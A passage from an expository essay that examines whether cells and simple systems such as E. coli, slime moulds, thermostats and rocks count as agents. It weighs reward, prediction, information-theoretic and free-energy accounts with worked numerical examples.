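where *h* is its history, *s* its internal sensory state and *a* its action. *I* measures how much one of these reveals about another, and β and λ set the price of that information. Behaviour that looks merely good enough may then be the best that the organism can afford. Marzen excludes bacteria on the strength of the maximin result, and even concludes that they do not really seek to climb gradients. In the wild, other bacteria eat the attractant, so a gradient disappears about as quickly as it forms.

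To explain the exception, Marzen proposes that a bacterium cannot understand its environment as including other organisms with their own desires, and so does best by assuming the worst. This is a conjecture, and it rests on a single kind of organism, as Marzen acknowledges. It is also in some tension with the steady climbing that Mattingly and colleagues measured in laboratory gradients, although the maximin result concerns which conditions shaped the response, and a cell with that response still climbs a gradient when there is one.

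If the information penalties β and λ are high enough, the best policy ignores the environment completely, so a system that responds to nothing can count as optimal. Marzen proposes a test that limits how freely a system can be called optimal. An experimenter would measure how much information the organism uses and how much reward it obtains, then check whether any policy could obtain more reward with the same information. The experimenter still has to define the reward beforehand, and Marzen does not say what it should be.

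There is also more than one way to derive the measured response. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State Behavior* (2005) derived a very similar curve without considering a worst case. It combined measures of how well cells perform at first in a gradient and in the long run, and found that a response that is good by one measure is bad by the other. The compromise between them closely resembles the measured response of *E. coli*.

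Behaviour alone also cannot distinguish a pessimist from a system that maximises its average in a harsh world. In the example with A and B, B has the higher average whenever fewer than three sevenths of gradients are stable. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often the ancestors of *E. coli* met each kind of gradient.

The environment affects which policy is best. Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, simulated several policies in changing chemical fields. Under the policy they call the "speculator", a cell compares the present concentration with its long-term average. It keeps tumbling on the spot if conditions are better than average and swims away if they are worse. Where food is patchy but changes slowly, this policy works as well as that of *E. coli*. It also accounts for the behaviour of another bacterium, *Rhodobacter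 sphaeroides*, when it grows with oxygen. Two cells could therefore pursue the same reward equally well while behaving quite differently.

### Consistent choice in slime moulds

An experimenter can test whether any fixed set of values could explain a system's choices, without choosing a reward in advance. If each option has its own value, adding a third option should not change how the system ranks the other two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a system can fail the test by violating it.

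The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* fails this test. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman of the University of Sydney offered it one food with 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and another with 5 per cent oatmeal in bright light, which damages the mould. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports that the moulds chose each equally often. The researchers then added a third food, also in the dark but with only 1 per cent oatmeal, which made it plainly worse than the 3 per cent food. Few moulds chose it, but about 80 per cent now went to the 3 per cent food and about 20 per cent to the one in the light. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes this shift in moulds that the researchers had starved.

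With fixed values, a third food could draw moulds away from the other two but could not make either of them more popular. The mould doesn't seem to assign a fixed penalty to light either. *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) reviews earlier work in which food had to be five times as concentrated before a mould would feed on it in the light. Yet in the 2011 experiment, 5 per cent oatmeal in the light was as popular as 3 per cent in the dark. Differences in hunger may explain the discrepancy.

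The way the mould moves suggests an explanation. When part of it touches food, that part pulses faster and draws in fluid. The tubes leading there thicken, and thicker tubes carry more fluid. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) models this kind of feedback. In the model, each option gains support according to its quality and the support it already has, and loses support at a constant rate.

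When the feedback is weak, support spreads across the options. In one case with three options, 36 per cent went to the best and 32 per cent to each of the others. When the feedback is strong, nearly all the support goes to one option, which may be a poorer one if it has a head start. The more options there are, the stronger the feedback must be before the model concentrates support on one. A strength that works well for two foods may therefore work badly for three, and adding a food can change the outcome even though the mould never compares values. House-hunting ant colonies, which have weaker feedback, can avoid this effect.

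Beekman and Latty think the mould's rule is good enough for most natural conditions, because foragers usually come across foods one at a time. One could also say that the mould maximises a reward that depends on which foods are present, and the two-line proof shows that such a reward exists. The experiment therefore rules out only a reward that gives each food a fixed value, which is the version that would have helped explain the mould's choices.

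Consistent choice is a poor test of agency because it excludes some agents and includes some things that are not agents. Humans, bees and birds also change their preferences when an experimenter adds a decoy option, and humans are agents if anything is. A rock that always rolls downhill would pass the test because its behaviour is perfectly consistent.

The case that slime moulds maximise a reward is stronger when the experimenter fixes the target. Beekman and Latty describe an experiment led by Audrey Dussutour, in which researchers first grew moulds on 35 diets and found that they did best with twice as much protein as carbohydrate. The researchers then offered the moulds 11 diets at once, none adequate alone. The moulds spread over several in the proportions needed to make up the best diet, assuming that the area a mould covers is a fair measure of what it eats.

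Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, tested the mould on a version of the two-armed bandit, a problem in which a player has to learn by trying which of two slot machines pays more. The mould could grow in two directions, meeting patches of food on the way, and usually settled on the direction with more food overall. According to *Thinking while Brainless*, an account from NJIT, where some of the researchers worked, the mould exploits each direction in proportion to the reward it has already met there. Its behaviour is therefore more than a reflex and depends on past reward, but it does not maximise reward.

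Some of the mould's other feats have simpler explanations. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, discusses a maze in which the mould found the shortest path to food at the centre. Chemicals from the food spread along the channels, and the mould only had to follow the gradient. The route was optimal because of how the chemicals spread, not because the mould compared routes.

### Fitness as the goal

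Fitness may be a reward that no observer has to invent. It is roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave, and natural selection tends to preserve traits that increase it. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha asks when biologists may treat an organism as if it were an agent with fitness as its goal.

Okasha finds some support for this way of thinking in organisms' flexible, goal-directed behaviour and in the fact that their traits are adaptations, which evolved because they helped earlier organisms to survive and reproduce. But he also requires what he calls unity of purpose, which means that the organism's traits must work together towards a single overall goal. If some traits evolved to serve one end and others to defeat it, we cannot assign a single goal to the whole organism.

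A rock fails these conditions because it has no adaptations, and a thermostat fails because its parts did not evolve. An eighty-year-old woman failed Kauffman's test but passes here, because these conditions depend on how her traits evolved and not on whether she can still reproduce. A bacterium mostly passes because nearly all its genes sit on one chromosome and reach the next generation together, so what helps one gene usually helps the rest.

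Unity of purpose can fail even in *E. coli*. Some cells carry plasmids, small separate rings of DNA, with genes for a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote. If a daughter cell fails to inherit the plasmid, the antidote runs out first and the poison kills or disables the cell. This helps the plasmid persist. Because unity can fail, Okasha's account, which requires it, is more informative than a definition that counts every living thing as an agent whatever its parts do.

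Fitness is also a less arbitrary choice of reward than most, because researchers can measure it by growing two strains together and seeing which takes over. They can still explain away a failure by proposing another benefit or a different ancestral environment. Selection does not always produce the best available trait. For instance, when an organism's success depends on what its neighbours do, a population can settle on behaviour that leaves everyone worse off.

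A deeper objection is that selection did the maximising and the cell only carries out the result. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made this distinction by calling organisms "adaptation-executers". Okasha also distinguishes biologists' talk of the organism as an agent from their talk of natural selection as an agent, as when they say that Mother Nature chose a trait. He is more sceptical of the second.

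The glycerol experiment supports the objection, since the optimum appeared only after hundreds of generations of selection. *Costs and Benefits of Motility in E. coli* (2020), from the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology, also supports it. Cells devote more resources to their swimming machinery when food is scarce and growth is slow, even where there is no gradient to climb. The institute's researchers think the cells are preparing for gradients they may meet later. Those resources are wasted in a flask without gradients, but the rule the cells follow presumably helped their ancestors often enough to persist.

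The fact that selection produced a bacterium's goal is not a sufficient objection, because selection also produced human hunger, and nobody concludes that a person looking for lunch is only carrying out the result of selection. But people who find a restaurant closed try somewhere else, and they stop going if they keep finding it closed. *E. coli* adjusts its swimming machinery to its growth, but it inherits the rule that connects them, and no one has seen a cell revise that rule because swimming brought it no food.

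## Does a cell predict its environment?

To apply a definition of agency based on reward, someone has to specify the reward. A definition based on prediction looks more objective, because researchers can measure how much a cell's state reveals about the future without deciding what the cell wants. But people who say that a cell predicts its environment may be making any of three claims.

A cell's state may carry information about the future, as a falling barometer does about tomorrow's rain. A cell may also compute a forecast, if some process inside it combines evidence into an estimate of a later condition and the cell acts on that estimate. An observer may also be able to predict what a cell will do without the cell forecasting anything, just as astronomers can predict the Moon's position centuries ahead.

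Evidence that a cell contains information about its environment need not show that the cell infers or predicts anything. Kim, Zorraquino and Tagkopoulos (2015), in *Microbial Forensics*, trained statistical models to infer the conditions in which *E. coli* was growing from the activity of its genes. For features such as oxygen level, growth phase and the presence of antibiotics, accuracy ranged from 70 to 98 per cent. The cells contained the information, but the inferences were made by the researchers' models and were about present conditions, not future ones.

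### Information about the future

Predictive information is the mutual information between a system's internal state *X* now and the state of its environment *E* some time τ later:

*I*(*X*ₜ; *E*ₜ₊τ) = *H*(*E*ₜ₊τ) − *H*(*E*ₜ₊τ | *X*ₜ)

Here *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains when the internal state is known. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) cites earlier work that uses this quantity to treat bacteria as "environmental prediction engines".

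Suppose a pond is rich in food half the time and poor the other half, with a 10 per cent chance of switching each hour. A cell has two internal states, and its state matches the pond's current condition 90 per cent of the time. The cell's current state therefore matches the pond's condition an hour later with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Knowing that state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the pond's condition an hour later from 1 bit to 0.68 bits, so the predictive information is 0.32 bits. It falls to 0.20 bits for two hours ahead and about 0.005 bits for ten.

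This cell registers only the present, but its state is informative about the next hour because the pond changes slowly. A stone that is usually warm in sunshine and cold under cloud would have the same 0.32 bits about the next hour's weather if the weather changed as rarely as the pond and the stone's temperature matched the weather as often as the cell's state matches the pond. Nearly any system whose state depends on its recent past has some predictive information if its environment is regular, so a positive value is not evidence of agency.

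The amount of information also doesn't show whether the system uses it well. If the pond switched 90 per cent of the time, the cell's state would match the next condition 18 per cent of the time. The predictive information would still be 0.32 bits, because a state that matches 18 per cent of the time is as informative as one that matches 82 per cent of the time. But a cell that prepared for the current condition to continue would usually be preparing for the wrong one.

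### Responses that come early

A response that begins before the condition it is useful for would be better evidence. When an animal swallows *E. coli*, the bacterium warms to 37°C in the mouth and then loses its oxygen in the gut. Tagkopoulos and colleagues (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, reasoned that warming alone might make the cells prepare for low oxygen. They warmed bacteria from 25 to 37°C, kept the liquid rich in oxygen, and measured gene activity across the genome. Genes for using oxygen became less active, even though the cells had plenty of it. Overall, the changes resembled those that follow a real loss of oxygen (correlation 0.39). For comparison, the low-oxygen response had a correlation of 0.11 with the response to osmotic stress and −0.06 with the response to ultraviolet light.

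To test whether heat and low oxygen simply affect the same chemistry, the researchers evolved a population under reversed conditions, in which oxygen arrived 40 minutes after each warming and disappeared 40 minutes after each cooling. In fewer than 100 generations, growth in warm, oxygen-rich conditions became more than 50 per cent faster. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation with the low-oxygen response was 0.53 in the original strain but only 0.19 in the evolved one, a faster weakening than a fixed chemical constraint would allow.

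Tagkopoulos and colleagues call this "associative learning". The review *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* says such learning implies that the learner has a mechanism for encoding mutual information. In *E. coli* that mechanism is the inherited connections between genes, which changed because some bacteria outgrew others, so no individual cell has to have learned anything. Tagkopoulos and colleagues also concede that some feature of the wild other than the journey into the gut could have produced the link.

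Part of the link between the responses to warming and oxygen loss can't be anticipation, because removing oxygen switched on the genes that protect cells from heat, even though warming comes first when a cell enters the gut. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the cell uses the two cues together to recognise where it is.

Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found a response that follows the order of events more closely. As it passes through the gut, *E. coli* meets the sugar lactose and then another sugar, maltose. Lactose switched on genes for using maltose, but maltose did not switch on those for lactose. Earlier exposure to lactose helped the cells when they met maltose, and bacteria that evolved with repeated exposure to lactose alone lost the early response. Because the link runs only one way, it is better evidence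 of anticipation than the link between heat and oxygen.

Even so, an early response need not involve much computation. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* forms fruiting bodies in response to starvation, and *The cognitive cell*, a review of bacterial behaviour, describes how it begins while food is still declining. It could do this by responding whenever food fell below a high enough threshold. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* reports that some cyanobacteria start preparing to fix nitrogen just before dark. They use an internal daily clock, which has no more information about when the sun will set than a wristwatch does.

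The strongest evidence that a network of genes can compute a forecast comes from a simulation. Tagkopoulos and colleagues let simulated networks evolve where food appeared soon after either of two signals, but not after both together. If the signals are independent and each is present half the time, neither predicts food by itself, so a network that only kept a trace of one signal would fail. The fittest network had 31 links, 11 of them essential. When only one signal arrived, it led to a protein that started production of the feeding machinery but blocked the last step. The machinery became active only after the signal had ended and the blocking protein had decayed, which was when the food came. When both signals arrived, they inactivated the proteins needed to start the process. The network's response therefore depended on both signals and was timed to food that had not yet arrived. The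 simulation shows that this kind of chemistry can compute a forecast, but it doesn't show that *E. coli* does so.

### The missing cold pulse

The slime mould *Physarum* can pick up a pattern within its own lifetime. Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, let moulds crawl along narrow lanes in warm, humid air. Three times, at regular intervals, they made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, and the moulds slowed down. The air then stayed warm and humid, but many moulds slowed again when the next cold pulse would have come. With hourly pulses, 60 per cent of the moulds did this at least once and 10 per cent did it three times.

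The researchers tried intervals from 30 to 90 minutes and found roughly similar rates. Changes with such periods are uncommon in nature, so the researchers argue that the mould has a general ability to pick up rhythms. After the slowing had died away, a single new pulse could bring it back, even though one pulse contains no information about an interval. This worked only for moulds that had experienced hourly pulses, not for those that had experienced pulses every 40 or 80 minutes, so the researchers were unsure whether to call it recall.

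The proposed model explains the mould's slowing without a forecast. It assumes that the mould contains many chemical oscillators, which have different periods and don't interact with one another. Each cold pulse shifts the oscillators' timing, and after three pulses those with periods close to the interval between pulses are in step. These oscillators continue after the pulses stop, so the mould slows at the times when further pulses would have come, until the oscillators drift apart. A new pulse can bring them back into step.

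A row of pendulums of different lengths, pushed by regular gusts of wind, would behave similarly. Those whose natural rhythm matched the gusts would keep swinging in time after the wind dropped. Their motion, like that of the mould's oscillators, would carry information about when the next push was due. But nothing in either system estimates whether the pulses or gusts will continue.

### Chemotaxis as a filter

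A filter here is a rule for updating the probability of something hidden as noisy readings arrive. Suppose a swimming cell is equally likely to be heading up or down a gradient, and it gets a reading three times as likely on the way up as on the way down. The probability that it is heading up rises to 75 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the cell reverses before the next reading, the probability falls to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. An optimal filter repeats these two steps according to the rules of probability, and no other use of the same readings gives a better estimate.

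Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021), in *Connection between the Bacterial Chemotactic Network and Optimal Filtering*, worked out the optimal filter for a cell in an exponential gradient and found that its equations are mathematically equivalent to a standard biochemical model of chemotaxis in *E. coli*. The effect of attractant on the receptors corresponds to the new evidence, and the slow adjustment by methyl groups corresponds to the step from 75 to 70 per cent, which allows for a possible change of direction.

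This is the closest evidence that real cells compute a forecast, although the filter predicts only a moment ahead and mainly estimates the present. It is "optimal" given the noisy signal it receives. Mattingly and colleagues found that the cell loses most of the available information before it reaches CheA, and no later processing can restore it.

An equivalence between equations also doesn't show whether the cell is really estimating anything. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, worked out when an observer may consistently read a system's states as probabilities that it updates correctly. Many systems allow only trivial readings of this kind, but some allow several. One of their examples is a machine that counts two kinds of event. An observer can read its state as an estimate of how biased an unknown coin is, or as a judgement about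 which of two known coins is producing the events. The machine's internal workings don't determine which reading is correct. The filter result therefore shows that chemotaxis can be described as estimation, which most systems can't be, except trivially. Whether a cell needs an internal model to predict is a separate question about representation.

### Predicting one's own future

Information theory can also measure how well a system predicts itself. In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. Their earlier 2014 version, which has the same title, describes an individual as "a sufficient predictor of its own future". They want a method that could find individuals on an unfamiliar planet without prior knowledge of membranes or genes, and that could count an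 ant colony or a culture as an individual if the data supported it.

Let *S* be the system's present state, *E* the environment's present state and *S*′ the system's next state. Together, *S* and *E* provide a certain amount of information about *S*′, which can be split in two ways:

*I*(*S*, *E*; *S*′) = *I*(*S*′; *S*) + *I*(*S*′; *E* | *S*)

*I*(*S*, *E*; *S*′) = *I*(*S*′; *E*) + *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*)

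The first line attributes to the system everything its own state predicts, and to the environment only what is left over. The second line does the reverse. Krakauer and colleagues take three scores from these lines. "Organismal individuality" is *I*(*S*′; *S*), how well the system's current state predicts its next one. "Colonial individuality" is *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*), how much the system's state adds to a prediction from the environment alone. "Environmental determination" is *I*(*S*′; *E* | *S*), how much the environment adds to a prediction from the system's state alone.

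Simple two-state systems can score highly:

| System | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer that copies the previous state of a room, which changes 10 per cent of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| A lamp with a push-button that someone presses at random, half the time | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A magnetic grain that its own heat flips 10 per cent of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

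The thermometer scores well because the room's temperature is steady, and it would score higher in a steadier room. Krakauer and colleagues found the same pattern in their two-state example, where strong coupling to a regular environment gave a high organismal score. They interpret this as the system adapting to its environment, but a system that passively copies its environment gets the same score. The lamp has the highest possible colonial score because predicting it requires knowing both whether it is on and whether someone has pressed the button.

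The scores also don't determine where an individual ends. Adding more of the surroundings to the system can raise the organismal and colonial scores but never lower them, so the whole world scores at least as high as any organism in it. The 2020 paper acknowledges this and says that precise boundaries would need a penalty for size.

Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, adjusted the score for size and applied it to 10,000 simulated ecosystems at each of several mutation rates. When mutation was rare, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. At a mutation rate of 0.042, single species scored highest. The adjustment is an improvement because either groups or single species can now score highest. Rajpal and colleagues describe the high-scoring groups as having greater "information-theoretic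 agency", but the score measures only how well past populations predict future ones.

Krakauer and colleagues' three scores all concern the causes of the system's own next state. None measures the system's effect on its environment, although their mathematical set-up includes a rule for that effect. Suppose someone cut the wire between a thermostat and its heater, and another heating system kept the room's temperature exactly as before. The thermostat's readings and its organismal score would stay the same.

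A record of what happened can't show what would have happened if something had been different. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) therefore adds interventions, in which an experimenter changes part of a system and follows the effects. Two exact copies of a pattern contain the same information, but changing one may not affect the other's future. Doubrovinski proves that two systems with identical histories can contain different individuals. An intervention would reveal the cut wire, because changing the thermostat's state would no longer change the room.

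### Adding action

Some recent proposals make prediction central to agency. In Crutchfield and Jurgens' theory, an agent has the smallest model that predicts its environment as well as possible. The model groups together all the pasts that lead to the same prediction. For the pond, only the latest condition matters, so the model needs just two states, however long the record. But their agent "only observes" and takes no actions, so a weather station that predicts well would count as an agent. They plan to drop this simplification in later work.

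Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, do include an action *A*. Their measure, bi-predictability, is the share of the total uncertainty that the next state has in common with the present state and action:

*P* = *I*(*S*, *A*; *S*′) / (*H*(*S*) + *H*(*A*) + *H*(*S*′))

For ordinary, non-quantum systems *P* can't exceed 0.5. A double pendulum, which takes no actions, scored about 0.48, and a trained software agent controlling a simulated running robot scored 0.33. A high score is therefore not a sign of agency, and Hafez and colleagues define agency by three further conditions:

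- Choice: *H*(*A* | *S*) is above zero, so the state does not fully determine the action.
- Effect: *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *S*) is above zero, so the action helps to predict the next state for someone who already knows the present one.
- Asymmetry: the uncertainty about the next state, given the present state and action, differs from the uncertainty about the present state and action, given the next state.

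The asymmetry condition adds little. The difference between the two uncertainties equals *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*) − *H*(*A* | *S*). In a system whose statistics are steady, *H*(*S*′) equals *H*(*S*), so the difference is −*H*(*A* | *S*), the negative of the choice term. Any steady system without actions must then have a difference of zero, as the researchers found for the pendulum.

A thermostat fails the other two conditions, so it is not an agent on this definition. Suppose it turns the heater on whenever the room is cold and off whenever it is warm. When the heater is on, the next reading is warm 90 per cent of the time, and when it is off, the next reading is cold 90 per cent of the time. The choice term is zero because the reading fixes the action. The effect term is also zero, because anyone who knows the reading already knows whether the heater is on.

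If a loose contact makes the thermostat do the opposite of what it should 10 per cent of the time, the choice term rises to 0.47 bits and the effect term to 0.21 bits. The faulty thermostat then passes all the conditions and counts as an agent, though its *P* is still 0.18, the same as before the fault. *E. coli* also passes, because its tumbles are partly random and change what it meets next, but passing doesn't distinguish it from a faulty thermostat. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position fails the choice condition, however well it plays.

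Even a working thermostat can pass the test, depending on what *S* includes. Many thermostats turn the heater on below one temperature and off above a slightly higher one. Between the two, the heater may be on or off, depending on what happened earlier. The thermostat therefore has a choice if *S* is the temperature alone, but not if *S* also includes the position of the switch.

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, uses a different test, which compares two predictors that are identical except that only one receives the system's action as an input. "Agency gain" is the error of the predictor without this input minus the error of the predictor with it. A second check replaces the input with zero while the real action continues, and measures how much the predictor's error grows. Under this test, a system has agency over a signal if the gain is positive and the error clearly grows in the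 second check. In Ye's experiments, the system was a small neural network that predicted four signals while its own output was added to one of them.

Ye defines agency verbally as a system's capacity to influence what it observes through its actions, and any working thermostat has that capacity. But the measured gain can still be zero. In the simple case, a good predictor can work out the heater's state from the temperature, so adding the action as an input doesn't improve its predictions. With the loose contact, adding the action does improve them, and the gain is positive. The thermostat contains no predictor of its own, so an engineer has to supply both the one that uses the action and the one that doesn't. The gain then measures how useful the heater's state is to the engineer.

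Ye also found that a system can use its own action to make predictions without keeping a readable record of it. A probe of the network's internal state identified only 12.3 per cent of the moments just after it had stopped acting, even though the network had been trained to record them.

These proposals fix one fault in Krakauer and colleagues' definition by excluding a thermometer or weather station that affects nothing, but none of them supplies a goal. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that it heated a warm room and left a cold one cold, its choice term, effect term, *P* and agency gain would all stay the same. These measures depend on how reliably states and actions lead to later states, and swapping the labels "warm" and "cold" doesn't change them, so they can't identify which temperature would count as success.

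## Does everything that persists minimise surprisal?

Unlike measures of prediction, the free energy principle provides a standard of success. By this standard, a system succeeds by staying in the states that are probable for its kind. A fish is usually in water, so a fish on land is in an improbable state and will soon die if it stays there.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others first used the free energy principle to explain brains. In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston applied it to life in general. Earlier versions of the argument held that systems that do not minimise free energy cannot exist. Friston found this somewhat tautological and reversed it, claiming that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy.

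### The argument in steps

Something that persists keeps returning to a small range of the states its parts could be in. Friston assumes that, over a long period, the share of time it spends in each state equals the probability *p* of finding it there at a random moment. The surprisal of a state is −ln *p*, which is low for common states and high for rare ones. The long-run average of surprisal is the system's entropy, which measures how widely the system spreads over its possible states. Keeping average surprisal low is therefore the same as staying in few states.

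The next step is to separate the system from its environment with a Markov blanket, a set of states that, once known, makes the states inside the system statistically independent of those outside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory and active states. External states can change the sensory states but not the active ones, and the reverse is true of internal states. Friston suggests that in a cell, the surface is the sensory part and the protein filaments beneath it are the active part.

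*E. coli* does not fit neatly into this division between sensory and internal states. Attractant outside the cell changes its receptors, but so do enzymes inside the cell that add and remove methyl groups. To keep the division, an observer has to count a receptor's binding site as sensory and the methyl groups on the same protein as internal.

Internal and external states do not interact directly, but they are correlated because both interact with the blanket. An observer can therefore interpret an internal state as a belief about external states. A belief here is a set of probabilities, and the cell need not be aware of anything.

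Variational free energy combines the belief with the surprisal. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, write it as

*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + *D*[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)]

Here *o* is an observation, *s* is the external state and *q* is the belief. The first term is the surprisal of the observation. The second is the divergence of the belief from the exact posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after the observation. The divergence is the average of ln(*q*/*p*) over the external states, weighted by *q*, where *p* is the posterior probability of each state. It is zero if the belief matches the posterior and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprisal.

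Active inference combines two ways a system can lower its free energy. The system can change its belief, which reduces the divergence, or act to change what it observes, which reduces the surprisal.

### An example with two patches

Suppose rich and poor patches are equally common, and a cell's sensor is right nine times in ten. It now reads "rich". The probability of this reading is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so its surprisal is 0.693 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The exact posterior is 90 per cent for "rich" and 10 per cent for "poor". The free energy depends on what the cell believes:

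| Belief (rich/poor) | Surprisal | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 |
| 90/10 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 10/90 | 0.693 | 1.758 | 2.451 |

The cell can't bring its free energy below 0.693 nats by changing its beliefs. Moving wouldn't help either, because the readings "poor" and "rich" are equally probable. The cell has a reason to move only if one reading is more probable than the other. Suppose that cells of this kind spend 90 per cent of their time in rich patches. The reading "rich" then has a probability of 0.82 and a surprisal of 0.198 nats, while "poor" has a surprisal of 1.715. A cell that swims from a poor patch to a rich one lowers its surprisal by about 1.5 nats, so the principle now gives the cell a goal based only on probabilities.

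But if these cells spend 90 per cent of their time in poor patches, the figures are reversed, and a cell lowers its surprisal by swimming away from food. A defender could reply that we should use the probabilities for a thriving cell. That gives the right answer, but it uses viability to choose the probabilities, when the principle was supposed to explain what counts as success.

### Friston's simulation

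Friston tested the argument on a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 units, which we can think of as large molecules. Each had a position and a changing chemical state. Units repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other weakly if their chemical states agreed. Friston prevented a randomly chosen third of them from influencing the others chemically.

After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston picked out the eight most interconnected units, using a record of which units had been close together. He treated these eight as the internal states and worked out their Markov blanket from the same record. They were clustered together, surrounded by the blanket, and the units that could not influence others had all ended up at the edge of the soup.

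He then tested whether the chemical states of the internal units could predict the movements of 82 external ones. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. For five external units, the real prediction was better than the best one in the control, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 trials. The unit with the most predictable movements was furthest from the internal units.

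"Predict" is misleading here, because the analysis used internal states from up to 16 seconds after each movement as well as before it. Friston points out that the internal changes linked to one large movement seemed to begin before it. But he also compares the result to pendulum clocks on a shared beam, which synchronise because each moves the beam slightly. The clocks' motions become correlated without either clock needing to infer anything about the other.

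In a final test, Friston stopped the internal, sensory or active units from influencing their neighbours chemically. In each case the cluster fell apart, which shows that its chemistry helped to hold it together. A correlation could not have shown this. The result is not very surprising, though, because Friston had made the attraction between units depend on their chemical states.

### From free energy to planning

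So far the system has only responded to its present observation. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, extend the idea to choices about the future. They assume that an agent is "precise", which means that a sufficiently detailed history of its environment determines everything it senses and does. They argue that people meet this condition because they are large enough to obey classical mechanics. From this assumption they derive a formula for the probability of a course of action *a*, given the agent's history:

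−ln *P*(*a*) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence between the events predicted to follow from an action and those the agent prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would still be if those predicted events were known. Their sum is the action's expected free energy, and the agent is more likely to take an action when this sum is lower. For example, people who lose their keys at night tend to look first under a street lamp, because what they see there will be unambiguous. The formula therefore covers exploration as well as the pursuit of preferred outcomes, whereas designers of reward-maximising systems often have to add a separate reward for curiosity.

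The derivation assumes less about agents than the word "prefers" implies. An agent's "preferences" are the probabilities of what will happen to it, given its history but not its next action. The formula then follows from the rules of conditional probability for anything that responds deterministically, including a rock rolling down a hillside. Taken literally, the assumption of determinism even makes the ambiguity zero when the number of possible observations is finite, because external events then determine what the agent observes.

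Da Costa and colleagues could exclude the rock because they also require an agent to have "autonomous" states. But they define these as the states that the agent has agency over, which makes the definition circular. The formula is more useful for simulating agents, though it doesn't help anyone find out whether a bacterium is an agent. A modeller chooses what a simulated agent predicts and prefers, and the trade-off between risk and ambiguity then determines its behaviour.

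### Rocks, flames and black holes

Friston thinks his criteria apply to almost every real system that settles into a stable pattern of states, which makes rocks an awkward case. In an online discussion of agency, a defender of the free energy principle argued that a rock has a lasting boundary but no interior, because a push on its surface moves the whole rock. Another participant objected that the inside of a rock is independent of the outside once we know the state of its surface, which is all a Markov blanket requires.

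The objection seems right. The defender's argument works for a push but not for heat, which can take days to reach the middle of a large boulder. The middle therefore has states of its own, and they carry information about past weather. Friston does not rely on the blanket to exclude stones. He suggests that living things have blankets with unusually low entropy, but acknowledges that a petrified stone has low entropy too. He therefore adds that living things act on their environment and keep moving among a limited number of states. The addition is sensible, but it means low surprisal is not enough for life or agency.

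Friston uses the blanket to exclude a candle flame, because gas streams from its surface so fast that any pattern of interaction among its molecules disappears almost at once. Yet a flame in still air can keep roughly the same shape and temperature for hours, so it does well by the standard of staying in few states. Whether it has a lasting boundary depends on whether we describe its molecules or the thin zone where fuel meets air. Cells also replace their molecules, though much more slowly, so cells and flames differ in degree.

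A participant in the same discussion tests definitions of agency on black holes, because black holes tend to satisfy definitions based on optimisation or compression. They also seem to satisfy this one, since a black hole has a lasting boundary and an interior that does not simply mirror whatever crosses it. The defender accepted this odd result and speculated that a black hole might be an agent that acts only internally, as the whole universe might be.

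Friston's division of the blanket into sensory and active states provides a better reply. According to general relativity, nothing inside a black hole can affect anything outside it, so its internal states cannot act on the world through active states. The definition can therefore exclude a black hole, but the exclusion depends on which states can affect which, not on surprisal.

### A bacterium in a constant environment

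The same defender argued that nothing can persist as an agent without learning. Conditions vary, and a system can survive in only some of them, so it has to observe its surroundings and steer towards those conditions. The environment also keeps changing, so a system with a fixed model will eventually steer wrongly and die.

A sceptic replied by imagining a species of bacterium that lives in an extremely uniform environment and, over many generations, loses all its machinery for observing and learning about its surroundings. It still regulates its internal chemistry and reproduces, so it would be strange if a theory based on self-preservation no longer applied to it. Mitchell and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when *E. coli* that evolved with lactose alone lost their early response to maltose.

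A defender could say that the argument was only meant to apply to variable environments. Learning would then be required for surviving change, but not for persistence in general.

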